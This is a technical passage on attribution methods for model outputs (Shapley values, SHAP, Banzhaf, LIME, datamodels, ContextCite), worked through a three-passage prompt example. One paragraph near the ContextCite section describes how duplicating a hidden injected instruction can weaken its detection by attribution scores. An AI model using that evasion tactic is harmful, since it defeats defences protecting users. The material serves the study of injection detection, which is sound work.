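To see why these demands leave only one answer, take a set function with a single interaction term, worth m(T) when all the members of T are present and 0 otherwise. Parts outside T never change it, so they get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and by completeness each score is m(T)/|T|. Every set function is a sum of functions like this, one for each interaction term, so linearity determines the rest:

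φ_i = the sum of m(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain i

The Shapley value therefore splits each interaction term equally among its members. In the three-passage example, this gives the same scores as averaging over the six orders.

| Interaction term | Value | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A, B | −6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| A, C | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
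| B, C | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A, B, C | −12 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Sum | 18 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Shapley values are linear, so we can also check the scores by splitting the example into simpler games. In the glove game, Stern and Tettenhorst give the left-hand glove 2/3 and each right-hand glove 1/6. The example is 12 times that game, with C as the left-hand glove and A and B as the right-hand gloves, plus 6 times an OR between A and B. C therefore gets 12 × 2/3 = 8, and A and B each get 12 × 1/6 + 6 × 1/2 = 5.

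### The same rule in climate modelling

Climate scientists have also proposed splitting interactions equally. They change several factors in a simulation, such as carbon dioxide and ice sheets, and want to divide the resulting change among the factors. In 2021 Lunt and colleagues proposed three ways to do so. One averages each factor's effect over all orders in which the factors can change, and another splits each interaction term equally among the factors involved. They showed that these two methods agree for up to four factors and conjectured that they agree for any number.

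In *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, Jansma (2026) recognised these two methods as the Shapley value, which settles the conjecture. The proof considers factors joining one at a time in a random order. Each factor switches on exactly those interaction terms whose other members are already present, so each term is credited entirely to its last member to join. Every member is equally likely to be last, so on average each gets an equal share.

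Lunt and colleagues wanted the contributions to account for the whole change, leave no residual, not depend on an arbitrary path, and reverse sign when the start and end states are swapped. Jansma points out that these four properties do not uniquely determine the Shapley value. Equal splitting was a further choice, which seems natural to people dividing a total.

Jansma's illustration uses a simple climate model with 14 factors and high emissions, which gives a total of 141.30 degree-years of warming above 2°C by 2100. The factors acting separately add up to only 108.85, so 23% of the total comes from interactions. Much of this is expected with a threshold, since two factors that each stay below 2°C can exceed it together. Carbon dioxide gets a score of 126.81 and methane 17.45, which together exceed the total, and the other twelve factors sum to about −3.

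The exact scores took 2^14 = 16,384 runs of the model. Sampling orders at random takes far fewer runs, and completeness holds exactly because the contributions along any single order sum to v(N). With 25 random orders, the median estimate took 292 runs, and its largest error for any factor was typically 4.76 degree-years. That is accurate enough to identify carbon dioxide as the main cause, but poor for the small factors. Using 50 orders, each paired with its reverse, took 546 runs and reduced the typical largest error to 0.52 degree-years. Pairing helps because a two-way term goes to one of its factors in an order and to the other in the reverse order. Each pair therefore splits two-way terms exactly, and the sampling error comes only from terms of three or more factors.

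### Which removals the scores get wrong

In the three-passage example, the Shapley values have the same errors as the matching Integrated Gradients scores, and only the total of 18 is right. Removing A changes nothing, but A scores 5. Removing A and B together causes a drop of 18, but their scores sum to 10.

These errors arise because Shapley values split each interaction term equally among its members. The removal effect r(S) includes the whole of every interaction term with a member in S, but the Shapley scores of S include only the shares of members of S. The removal effect therefore exceeds the sum of the scores by the shares of those terms that go to parts outside S. For A and B, these are C's shares, which total 6 + 6 − 4 = 8, the difference between the removal effect of 18 and the score sum of 10.

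Shapley values give the wrong removal effect for a set when a term has members both inside and outside it. They are exact for any group whose members interact only with each other. For example, when a document contains two copies of a fact and no other passage interacts with them, the Shapley values correctly predict the effect of deleting both copies but wrongly predict the effect of deleting one. Leave-one-out scores are exact for any single part, but fail when a set contains several members of the same term.

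The sign reversal that Lunt and colleagues asked for also implies that a part has the same Shapley value whether it is computed from v or from the removal effects r. Switching from v to r turns OR into AND and AND into OR, so both must get the same scores, 1/2 for each feature. A user who sees these scores cannot tell whether removing one feature will destroy the output or leave it unchanged.

### SHAP's version of the axioms

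Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They noticed that six existing methods, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (of which ε-LRP is a variant), all explain an output as a constant plus one number per feature. They then asked which explanation of this form has three properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness requires a score of 0 for features that are absent from the original input. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, the feature's score does not fall.

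Consistency replaces linearity and is easier to defend, because it would be odd for a feature to lose credit after a change that made it at least as useful in every context. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem builds on a 1985 result by Young, who also required symmetry. They regard symmetry as redundant in their setting, but a simple rule shows that it is not. The rule always adds the passages in the order A, B, C and scores each by what it contributes when added, which gives 6, 0 and 12. These scores are complete, and the rule is consistent because no passage's score can fall when its contributions rise or stay the same. Missingness imposes no constraint here, because all three passages are present. But the rule violates symmetry, since A and B are interchangeable and get different scores. With symmetry as an explicit condition, the theorem holds, and every complete and symmetric rule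 other than Shapley values must sometimes violate consistency.

The axioms do not determine v. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, and this expectation depends on how the features correlate. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, Kernel SHAP, usually fills in the missing features as if they were independent of the present ones. The two versions of v can give different scores for the same prediction.

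### The best fit subject to completeness

The Shapley value is also the answer to a problem that mentions no axioms. Among all lists of numbers with a(N) = v(N), it minimises

the sum of w(|S|) · (v(S) − a(S))² over all subsets S except the empty set and N

where the weight for a set of s parts is w(s) = 1/C(n − 2, s − 1), and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Faigle and Grabisch trace this result to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee found it independently and used it to compute SHAP values by weighted linear regression.

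Faigle and Grabisch appear to print the reciprocal of the correct weight, C(n − 2, s − 1) instead of 1/C(n − 2, s − 1). Lundberg and Lee's weight, (n − 1)/(C(n, s) · s · (n − s)), simplifies to 1/(n · C(n − 2, s − 1)), which also has the binomial in the denominator. The error has no effect with three parts, because every weight is then 1 either way, but it can change the scores with four or more. Suppose the output is 1 when parts 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise. With four parts, the correct weights for sets of one, two and three parts are 1, 1/2 and 1, and they give scores of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. The inverted weights of 1, 2 and 1 give 7/24 to each of the first three parts and 1/8 to the fourth, even though the fourth never affects the output.

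Because of completeness, the error from inserting a set is the same size as the error from removing all the other parts, and the weights for set sizes s and n − s are equal. The Shapley value is therefore also the best fit to the removal effects under the same constraint. In the three-passage example, the squared errors for the Shapley values (5, 5, 8) sum to 132, compared with 180 for the complete scores from the first section (3, 3, 12) and 135 for the second version of Integrated Gradients (4.5, 4.5, 9). All three lists have the same total absolute error, 24, so calling the Shapley value the best fit depends on squaring the errors.

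The fit also depends on the weights. With ten parts, a set of one or nine parts counts 70 times as much as a set of five. The 252 sets of five together have only about a third of the total weight of the ten single parts. The fit therefore gives more weight to removals of very few parts or nearly all of them. Somebody who plans to remove about half the parts has no reason to prefer these weights. Equal weights without the completeness constraint give the Banzhaf value.

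### Two models with the same scores

A list of n scores cannot preserve 2^n − 1 values of v, so different models must sometimes share their scores. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals* (2021), give a pair of examples:

f₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and f₂ = x₁ + 2x₂x₃

The features are independent with mean 0, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Both models output 3, and each feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both.

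| Features removed | Sum of Shapley values | Effect in f₁ | Effect in f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁, x₂ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| x₁, x₃ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The scores match every removal effect in f₁ but only three in f₂: those for removing x₁ alone, x₂ and x₃ together, and all the inputs. Each of these removals takes out both of the interacting inputs, x₂ and x₃, or neither. Although x₁ and x₂ have equal scores, raising x₂ slightly also increases f₂ twice as much as raising x₁ by the same amount.

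Their other example is an admissions rule with the score g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, d is 1 or −1 for the two departments, and a positive score means admission. In the department with d = 1, a woman scores 0 and is rejected, while a man scores 2 and is admitted, so gender decides the outcome there. If g and d are independent and average 0, either feature alone adds 1 to the woman's score and both together add 0, so the interaction term is −2. Each feature's Shapley value is 1 plus half the interaction term, so both values are 0.

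The zeros appear only for this kind of applicant. A woman who applies to the other department gets in, and the same calculation gives 2 for her gender and 0 for her department. An auditor who compared explanations across many applicants would therefore see that gender matters, but the rejected woman would not, because she sees only her own explanation.

### Measuring what the scores leave out

Kumar and colleagues address this by attaching a warning to each score. The warning relies on a geometric construction by Stern and Tettenhorst, who place the subsets of n parts at the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Each edge connects a set to the same set with one part added, and the number on the edge is that part's marginal contribution. With three passages, there are 8 corners and 12 edges. To isolate part i, they keep the numbers on the edges that add i and put 0 on all other edges. They then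 look for a set function v_i whose changes along the edges equal these numbers.

An exact v_i exists only if i does not interact with any other part. To see why, take a square face of the cube whose edges add i and another part j. There are two routes from the bottom corner to the top. If i is added first, v_i changes by i's contribution without j, then by 0. If j is added first, v_i changes by 0, then by i's contribution with j. The total change must be the same on both routes, so i must contribute the same amount with and without j. This must hold on every face whose edges add i and another part, so i's marginal contribution must be constant.

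When no exact v_i exists, Stern and Tettenhorst choose the v_i that minimises the sum of squared errors over all the edges. This is an orthogonal projection onto the edge patterns that set functions can produce. The functions v_i for all the parts add up to v, and v_i(N) is the Shapley value of i. Kumar and colleagues call the list of remaining errors the Shapley residual of i. It is zero exactly when i's marginal contribution is the same for every set it joins.

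For the OR of two features, the edges that add the first feature have values 1 and 0. The closest v₁ assigns 3/4 to the first feature alone, 1/4 to the second alone and 1/2 to the two together. It is off by 1/4 on each of the four edges, so the residual has length 1/2. AND gives the same errors with opposite signs, so its residual has the same length. With two parts, the length is always half the size of the interaction term. In the admissions rule, both features therefore have Shapley values of 0 but residuals of length 1, from which the rejected applicant can tell that the zeros leave something out.

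In the three-passage example, dividing the length of each passage's residual by the length of its marginal contributions gives 0.56 for A and B and 0.37 for C. These figures come from the same calculation, not from the paper. They are consistent with A's contributions (6, 0, 18 and 0) varying more than C's (0, 12, 12 and 12).

A group's residual is the sum of its members' residuals. In f₂, the residual of x₁ is zero and those of x₂ and x₃ are not, but the residual of x₂ and x₃ as a group is zero. A user can infer from this pattern that x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other. Kumar and colleagues proved that if a model is the sum of a function of a group's features and a function of the remaining features, the group's residual is zero under Kernel SHAP's definition of v. Inferring this structure from a zero residual is less safe, because the residual describes only one input. For example,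 when x₂ and x₃ are both 0, their individual residuals in f₂ are zero even though the model multiplies them.

When v uses conditional expectations, residuals also depend on correlation in the data. For the linear model x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1), with correlation α between the features, the Shapley values are 1 + α and 3 − α, and both residuals have length 2α. The scores equal the weights at α = 0, but at α = 1 both scores are 2, even though one weight is three times the other. Under this definition, a group's residuals are zero only if the group is independent of the other features in the data as well as separate from them in the model.

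The main experiment used 20,560 records from an office. A small decision tree used the light level and the hour to predict whether anyone was in the room. Its ROC-AUC, which measures how well it ranks occupied moments above empty ones, was 0.991 out of 1. Kumar and colleagues computed exact scores and residuals for 1,000 test records. In a cluster of records with light levels around 320, light had a score near zero but a large residual.

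One of these records has light 320 and hour 10. The average prediction is 0.24. Knowing only the light raises it to 0.40, knowing only the hour gives 0.25, and knowing both gives 0.01. (The paper's text gives this last prediction as 0.25, but the differences in its diagram fit only 0.01.) Light therefore adds 0.16 when the hour is unknown and subtracts 0.24 when the hour is known, so its Shapley value is the average of these effects, −0.04. Removing light while keeping the hour would raise the prediction from 0.01 to 0.25, a much larger change than the score suggests.

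Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested whether residuals help people make better decisions, and that residuals may be as easy to misread as the scores. Their experiments reduce each residual to its length, which discards most of the information in it. Computing exact residuals requires v for every subset, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. Sampling orders, as Jansma does, removes this requirement only for the scores.

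The size of a residual also depends partly on a convention, the choice of edge weights. Stern and Tettenhorst show that using other weights that depend only on the size of the set changes the functions v_i everywhere except at N. In the glove game, the left-hand glove's function gives that glove alone 5/12 with equal weights and 16/31 with weights that grow with the size of the set. The choice of weights does not affect whether a residual is zero, but it may affect how two non-zero residuals compare.

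Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *InstaSHAP* that Shapley values are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if none of those models has feature interactions. As an easier check, they propose training a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. If it is as accurate as the original model, they regard SHAP as generally trustworthy for that dataset. Such models often do well on tabular data, sometimes with a few pairwise terms, but they were far less accurate than the original model in the paper's experiment on classifying birds in photographs.

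Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Their own results show that when features correlate, additive models can represent some functions that have interactions in v. The model in the first section that adds two identical columns is additive and would pass. With conditional expectations, its v is an OR, so each column has a Shapley value of x but a removal effect of 0. The test can detect synergy that the model's accuracy depends on, but it misses redundancy in the data.

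### Dividing a total and predicting a removal

The axioms make sense when there is a sum to divide. Suppose a search company has 18 euros to pay the owners of the three passages. Leave-one-out scores would pay 12 to the owner of C and nothing to the owners of A and B, even though the answer needs one of their passages, leaving 6 euros unpaid. The Shapley value pays out the full amount and treats the owners of A and B alike. Consistency also ensures that no owner is paid less because their passage became more useful.

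Someone who wants to shorten the prompt needs to know the effects of deletions rather than how to divide a total. Deleting A causes no drop and deleting both A and B causes a drop of 18, but neither fact can be worked out from the scores of 5 and 5. Apart from the total, the axioms require scores to match removal effects only for parts that never have any effect. The proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms is therefore not evidence that its scores predict other removals. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues on similar grounds that the game-theoretic problem does not match what people use these explanations for.

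They also find difficulties within fair division, one of which is that the shares depend on what counts as a separate part. Adding an exact copy of a feature to a model's input changes the Shapley values even when the model behaves identically on all real data. They note that two fairness audits could therefore disagree about a sensitive feature if only one of them counts a perfect proxy for it as a separate feature.

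The same thing happens with passages. With only A and C in the prompt, the revenue figure gets 12 and the exchange rate 6. Adding B, a copy of A, gives A and B 5 each and the exchange rate 8, so the revenue figure's total falls to 10. A third copy gives 3 to each copy and 9 to the exchange rate. If A's owner had planted that third copy, his total would rise from 5 to 6, while B's owner's would fall from 5 to 3. Duplicating a passage makes it look worthless under leave-one-out, but can raise its owner's total under the Shapley value.

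Kumar and colleagues also criticize linearity, which game theorists have described as mathematically convenient and which gives the Shapley value much of its uniqueness. Without linearity, a rule could give null players 0 and divide the total equally among the others, so the three passages would each get 6. Such a rule is useless on a linear model because it ignores the weights. But Kumar and colleagues point out that the Shapley value also divides the output equally when the model is a product of independent features with mean 0, whether a feature's value is 0.1 or 10.

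This second objection is weaker for removals. Removing any feature from such a product reduces the expected output to 0, so equal scores rank the single removals correctly, although each score is too small. But equal scores mislead someone who wants to know which feature to adjust. One can also defend the Shapley value without assuming linearity, by using Young's theorem and requiring consistency instead. Equal division among non-null players violates consistency, because one player's share can fall when only the other players' contributions change.

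Shapley values can also differ from the explanations people prefer. Kumar and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was individually necessary. With v equal to 1 for long wings, this is the glove game. The Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, while leave-one-out gives the temperature 1 and each mutation 0, which is closer to how people explain the case. But someone asking what produced the long wings would not learn from the two zeros that at least one mutation was needed.

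Symmetry can also be questioned, because it treats all orders of arrival as equally relevant. Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019 to average only over selected orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes. In the three-passage example, one could argue that the exchange rate in C is useless without a revenue figure to convert, and so drop the two orders in which C comes first. Averaging over the other four gives A, B and C scores of 3, 3 and 12. The score for C now equals its removal effect, but A and B together score only 6, while removing both still has an effect of 18.

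## Fitting an additive model to random removals

Occlusion scores exactly predict the effect of removing any one part, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values exactly predict the effect of removing all the parts together. Another approach chooses the scores that minimize the average squared error of their predictions over a fixed probability distribution on subsets of the parts. It doesn't guarantee an exact prediction in either case.

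### Equal weights give the Banzhaf value

The task is to choose an intercept b and one score per part so as to minimise

the sum of w(S) · (v(S) − b − a(S))² over all subsets S

where w(S) is the probability of drawing S and a(S) is again the sum of the scores in S. The fit that produces Shapley values has a similar form, but it must also satisfy completeness.

After S is removed, the fitted model predicts an output of b plus the scores of the remaining parts, so the predicted drop from v(N) is a(S) plus a constant, v(N) − b − a(N).

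If every subset has the same weight, the best scores are the Banzhaf values. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) credit this result to Hammer and Holzman in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*. It holds because parts are present independently of one another when all subsets are equally likely. Marichal and Mathonet (2014) show in *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* that each part then gets the same score as it would if the model contained only that part. That score is the average output with the part minus the average output without it, which is the part's average marginal contribution over all subsets of the others.

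In the three-passage example, v averages 12 over the four subsets that contain A and 6 over the four that don't, so A scores 6. B has the same averages and also scores 6. C's averages are 13.5 and 4.5, so it scores 9. The scores sum to 21. Since v averages 9 over all eight subsets and each passage is present in half of them, the intercept is 9 − 21/2 = −1.5. The constant for removals, 18 + 1.5 − 21, also happens to be −1.5.

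| Parts removed | True effect | Sum of Banzhaf scores | Sum plus constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| A | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| C | 12 | 9 | 7.5 |
| A, B | 18 | 12 | 10.5 |
| A, C | 12 | 15 | 13.5 |
| B, C | 12 | 15 | 13.5 |
| A, B, C | 18 | 21 | 19.5 |

None of the eight predictions in the last column is exact. Their squared errors sum to 126, the lowest possible for an additive model here, and R² (the share of the variance in v that the fit explains) is 0.71. Shapley values with no intercept give a total squared error of 132, so giving up completeness improves accuracy only slightly in this case.

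Faigle and Grabisch leave out the intercept when they restate Hammer and Holzman's result, which is false without it. If the prediction for the empty set has to be 0, the equal-weight fit gives scores of 5.25, 5.25 and 8.25, with a squared error of 130.5.

The scores total 21 because of how the Banzhaf value divides interaction terms. Each member of a set T gets m(T)/2^(|T| − 1). For a pair this is half each, as with Shapley values, but for a triple it is a quarter each, which leaves a quarter of the term unassigned. The three-way term of −12 therefore lowers the total by only 9, so the scores sum to 3 more than v(N).

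### The distribution decides which removals matter

Equal weights amount to tossing a fair coin for each part. Marichal and Mathonet also solve the problem for a biased coin that keeps each part with probability p. The score of part i becomes

the sum of m(T) · p^(|T| − 1) over all sets T that contain i

Part i completes the pattern T only when all the other members of T are present, which happens with probability p^(|T| − 1). In the example, A and B each score 6 + 6p − 12p², and C scores 24p − 12p².

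| Probability of keeping a passage | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 5.25 | 18.75 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 11.25 | 18.75 |
| Close to 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

These scores include those of several earlier methods. The first row scores each passage by its value when it is the only one present, and the last row gives the leave-one-out scores. Averaging the formulas over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values, which are 5, 5 and 8.

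An analyst who expects to delete about a tenth of a prompt could therefore fit with p = 0.9, which gives scores of 1.68, 1.68 and 11.88. Those scores badly underestimate the effect of deleting both A and B, but at p = 0.9 only 1% of draws delete both, so the fit gives that case little weight.

Choosing an attribution method is thus partly a choice of which removals matter. But some linear rules for turning v into scores do not correspond to any weighting of subsets. Doubling every Banzhaf value is a linear rule, but no weighting can produce it, because when v is additive, its true scores have zero error under any weights and the doubled scores do not. Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear rule solves some least-squares problem, and that every least-squares problem with linear constraints yields a linear rule. Their proof of the first half uses the rule's own scores as the target of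 the fit, so it does not provide weights on subsets.

### LIME's weights and penalty

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a single prediction by fitting an additive model to the outputs for randomly masked versions of the input. Unlike the equal-weight fit, it gives more weight to versions close to the original, using a weighting that the user can choose. It also usually adds an L1 (lasso) penalty, proportional to the sum of the scores' absolute values, which sets small scores to exactly zero and so keeps the explanation short.

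Suppose the weight of a subset of the three passages falls to a third with each passage removed. This is equivalent to keeping each passage independently with probability p = 3/4, and the scores are 3.75, 3.75 and 11.25. Now add a penalty to the average squared error, equal to λ times the sum of the scores' absolute values. Because the passages are kept or removed independently, the penalty lowers every positive score by λ/(2p(1 − p)), stopping at zero. With λ = 1.5, the reduction is up to 3 for equal weights (p = 1/2) and up to 4 for the weights that favour small removals (p = 3/4).

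| Fit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Small removals favoured | 3.75 | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| Equal weights, with penalty | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Small removals favoured, with penalty | 0 | 0 | 7.25 |

The last explanation includes only the exchange rate, although the model cannot answer without a revenue figure. Favouring small removals lowers the scores of the two copies of that figure, because the model can still use one when the other is removed, and the penalty then sets both scores to zero. In a small random sample, chance differences can also leave one copy with a positive score and the other with zero, even though the two are interchangeable.

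### Fitting from a sample of subsets

With more than about 20 parts, running the model on every subset is impractical, so all of these scores must be estimated from a sample. An additive fit helps with this even when it is not the score being estimated. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many estimators of Shapley and Banzhaf values have the same leading error term, which depends on how the subsets are drawn and on a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for v. One computes the surrogate's Shapley values exactly, which is trivial for an additive function, and uses the sample only to correct for the difference between v and the surrogate.

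A surrogate can help estimate Shapley values even when its own scores differ from them. Suppose someone estimates A's Shapley value by drawing one of the eight subsets at random and multiplying v by whatever factor makes the estimate correct on average. This estimate has a variance of 671. The equal-weight fit gives A a score of 6, while A's Shapley value is 5. Subtracting that fit from v first, and adding its score for A back at the end, still reduces the variance to 45, so the same accuracy takes about a fifteenth as many runs.

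Liu and colleagues use this to design an estimator called EASE. It first evaluates the model on a pilot sample of subsets, which it uses to learn a surrogate and a better distribution for drawing the remaining subsets. In their experiments, EASE had lower error than existing estimators for the same number of model evaluations.

### Datamodels for training examples

The parts can also be training examples. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) asked how an image classifier's output on one image depends on which examples it was trained on. Each data point for the fit requires training a new network on S alone to obtain v(S).

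"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" draws random subsets containing a fixed fraction of the training set. It trains 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs, at about 17 seconds per network. For every target image, it records the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, and fits one weight per training example with an L1 penalty. It uses the margin rather than a record of right or wrong because the margin retains the network's confidence and suits a linear fit better.

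On new random subsets of the same size, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins averaged over repeated training runs. Because of the averaging, this figure leaves out the randomness of any single run. They also used the weights to choose which training images to remove. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images was enough to make the classifier misclassify the test image. When they mislabelled the chosen images instead, 35 were enough.

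The high correlation applies to random halves and implies less about other removals. Every subset has exactly 25,000 images, so adding the same amount to all the weights and lowering the intercept to compensate leaves the predictions for these subsets unchanged. The data therefore determine only the differences between weights, and the penalty sets their overall level. That level affects any prediction made by adding up the weights of images removed from the full training set.

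Redundancy is the other limit. Suppose any one of a group of g training images is enough to produce the full effect on the target. By the formula for a biased coin, each image's weight is (1 − p)^(g − 1) times that effect, where p is the fraction of the data kept. With five such images, each gets about 66% of the effect when p is 0.1, 6% when p is 0.5 and 0.4% when p is 0.75. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels at several fractions and reported that the most useful fraction depends on the purpose, as one would expect if training sets contain groups like this.

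Linear datamodels are still in use. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), a study of whether training data influences small and large models in the same way, adopts them as a reasonable approximation. *Datamodel-Based Data Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2025) applies the idea to controllers that steer a system using recorded data. For a simulated vehicle in ten situations, the researchers compared the predicted and actual control costs for 100 random subsets of the data, and the rank correlation averaged 0.71.

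They then took the subset that the additive model rated best. Its true cost was in the best 15% in eight of the ten situations and in the best 25% in all ten. They regard this as near-best, but if the comparison is with random subsets, seven random picks would include one in the best 15% on average. With the largest amount of selected data they tested, the controller needed a quarter to a twentieth of the computation it needed with all the data, and its tracking error was 1.1 to 1.6 times as large.

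### ContextCite for passages in a prompt

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to the text a language model reads before answering. The parts are usually sentences. ContextCite keeps each one with probability 1/2, deletes the rest and records the probability p that the model assigns to its original answer given what remains. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), because a sum of scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and then fits one weight per sentence with an L1 penalty.

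In one ContextCite example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences account for most of the answer's probability, and removing both has about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each alone. ContextCite needed 32 runs of the model for this text, compared with 98 for leave-one-out. When independent coin tosses decide which sentences to remove, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

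The evidence that few sentences matter comes from a test that misses repeated facts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant only if deleting it alone at least doubled or halved the answer's probability. If two sentences state the same essential fact, neither would count, because deleting one leaves the other.

The ContextCite paper measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 for training data. The LDS is computed by drawing new random subsets, adding up the scores of the parts each subset keeps, and taking the rank correlation between these sums and the model's actual outputs. Across three benchmarks and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or text similarity. The sentences it found were also more influential than those found with Kernel SHAP's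 weighting, especially with few runs.

Like the correlations in the Sensitivity-n tests, the LDS does not depend on the scale of the scores. Over all eight subsets in the three-passage example, the LDS is 0.83 for the Banzhaf scores and 0.52 for the leave-one-out scores. It is also 0.83 for the Shapley values, because they rank the subsets in the same order as the Banzhaf scores do.

When the parts were individual words, ContextCite still matched or beat the alternatives, but its LDS was lower than with sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because an answer depends on many words, which would make the L1 penalty less suitable, or because words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

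### Why a good fit can hide redundancy

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the additive fit to fail when many sentences contain the same information. They advise users to hold out a few random deletions and check how well the scores predict their effects. This check can catch a fact that appears two or three times, but it works less well as the number of copies grows.

Adding more copies of passage A to the example and repeating the equal-weight fit shows why. With k copies of the revenue figure in total, each copy scores 12/2^(k − 1) and the exchange rate scores 12(1 − 1/2^k).

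| Copies of the revenue figure | Score of each copy | Score of the exchange rate | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | 10.5 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 11.6 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 12.0 | 0.995 |

With ten copies, the fit is almost perfect on random subsets, but the copies' scores sum to about 0.23, while deleting all ten loses all 18 units. A random subset omits every copy only once in 1,024 draws on average, so a sample of 32 subsets has about a 3% chance of including one that does. A held-out sample of the same size is just as unlikely to reveal the problem. The scores are accurate for the distribution they were fitted to, but not for deleting every copy. Shapley values decline much less because they also give weight to very small subsets, so the ten copies would still have a combined Shapley value of about 7.1.

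Copies of a fact can also exist outside the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that if the model already knows a fact from training, deleting the sentence that states it may change nothing. They also describe an answer that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. ContextCite scores the second statement with the first already in place, so the source sentence that gives his birth year may get no credit for his age.

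They also tested whether the scores can find instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text. In 90 of 91 successful attacks of one kind on Llama-3-8B, the planted text had the highest score. An attacker can hide an instruction from leave-one-out by planting it twice. This works less well against these scores because each copy still gets half the effect, but with ten copies, each gets only 1/512 of it.

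### Can a transformer be additive at all?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot represent additive functions of their input tokens except in trivial cases. An additive function here is the sum of one weight per token plus a constant, where each weight may depend on the token's position.

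The proof considers texts that repeat a single token once, twice, three times and so on. In each attention layer, a transformer takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. If all the tokens are the same, the vectors are identical, and their average is that same vector however many there are. This holds in every later layer too, so the final output does not change with the length of the text. An additive function changes by the token's weight with each repetition, so it stays the same only if that weight is zero. The transformer and the additive function can therefore agree on every text only if the function is constant or depends on the first token alone.

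This argument assumes a transformer without positional embeddings, which real models use to represent each token's position. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a network of reasonable size could not use those embeddings to undo the averaging for every possible text. The proof also assumes that the text contains only the repeated token. If the text also includes a start marker or a fixed question, adding copies of the repeated token increases its share of the text and shifts the average, so the output can change with length.

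Their experiments used standard models with positional embeddings. They generated short texts from ten words whose true effects were additive and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on them. They then tested the models on repetitions of the word "perfect". The transformers' outputs barely changed with length, whereas those of a simple two-layer network came close to the correct straight line. Such repetitions would almost never occur in the training texts, so the result shows how transformers extrapolate more than how they behave on typical inputs.

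The theorem rules out exact equality over all possible texts. LIME and ContextCite need only a good approximation on shortened versions of one text. The proof gives no lower bound on the error of such an approximation, and it does not rule out an exact fit when all the tokens in the text are different. It does show that, in the transformers it covers, a second copy of the only token in a text is redundant.

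Leemann and colleagues also measured approximate fits. Their surrogate, SLALOM, gives each token a value and an importance, and outputs the average of the values weighted by the exponentials of the importances. They deleted up to ten random tokens from a text and predicted the change in the output of models that judge reviews. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the best method with one number per token. But on a test that uses only the ranking of tokens, Shapley values did as well as a version of SLALOM reduced to one number per token, so much of SLALOM's advantage lies in predicting the size of effects.

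An average handles redundancy well but cannot represent synergy. In the three-passage example, SLALOM could give A and B values of 6 and would then correctly predict 6 for the two together. With C at 0, SLALOM's prediction for A and C must lie between 0 and 6, but the true value is 18.

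## Language-model components that compensate for one another

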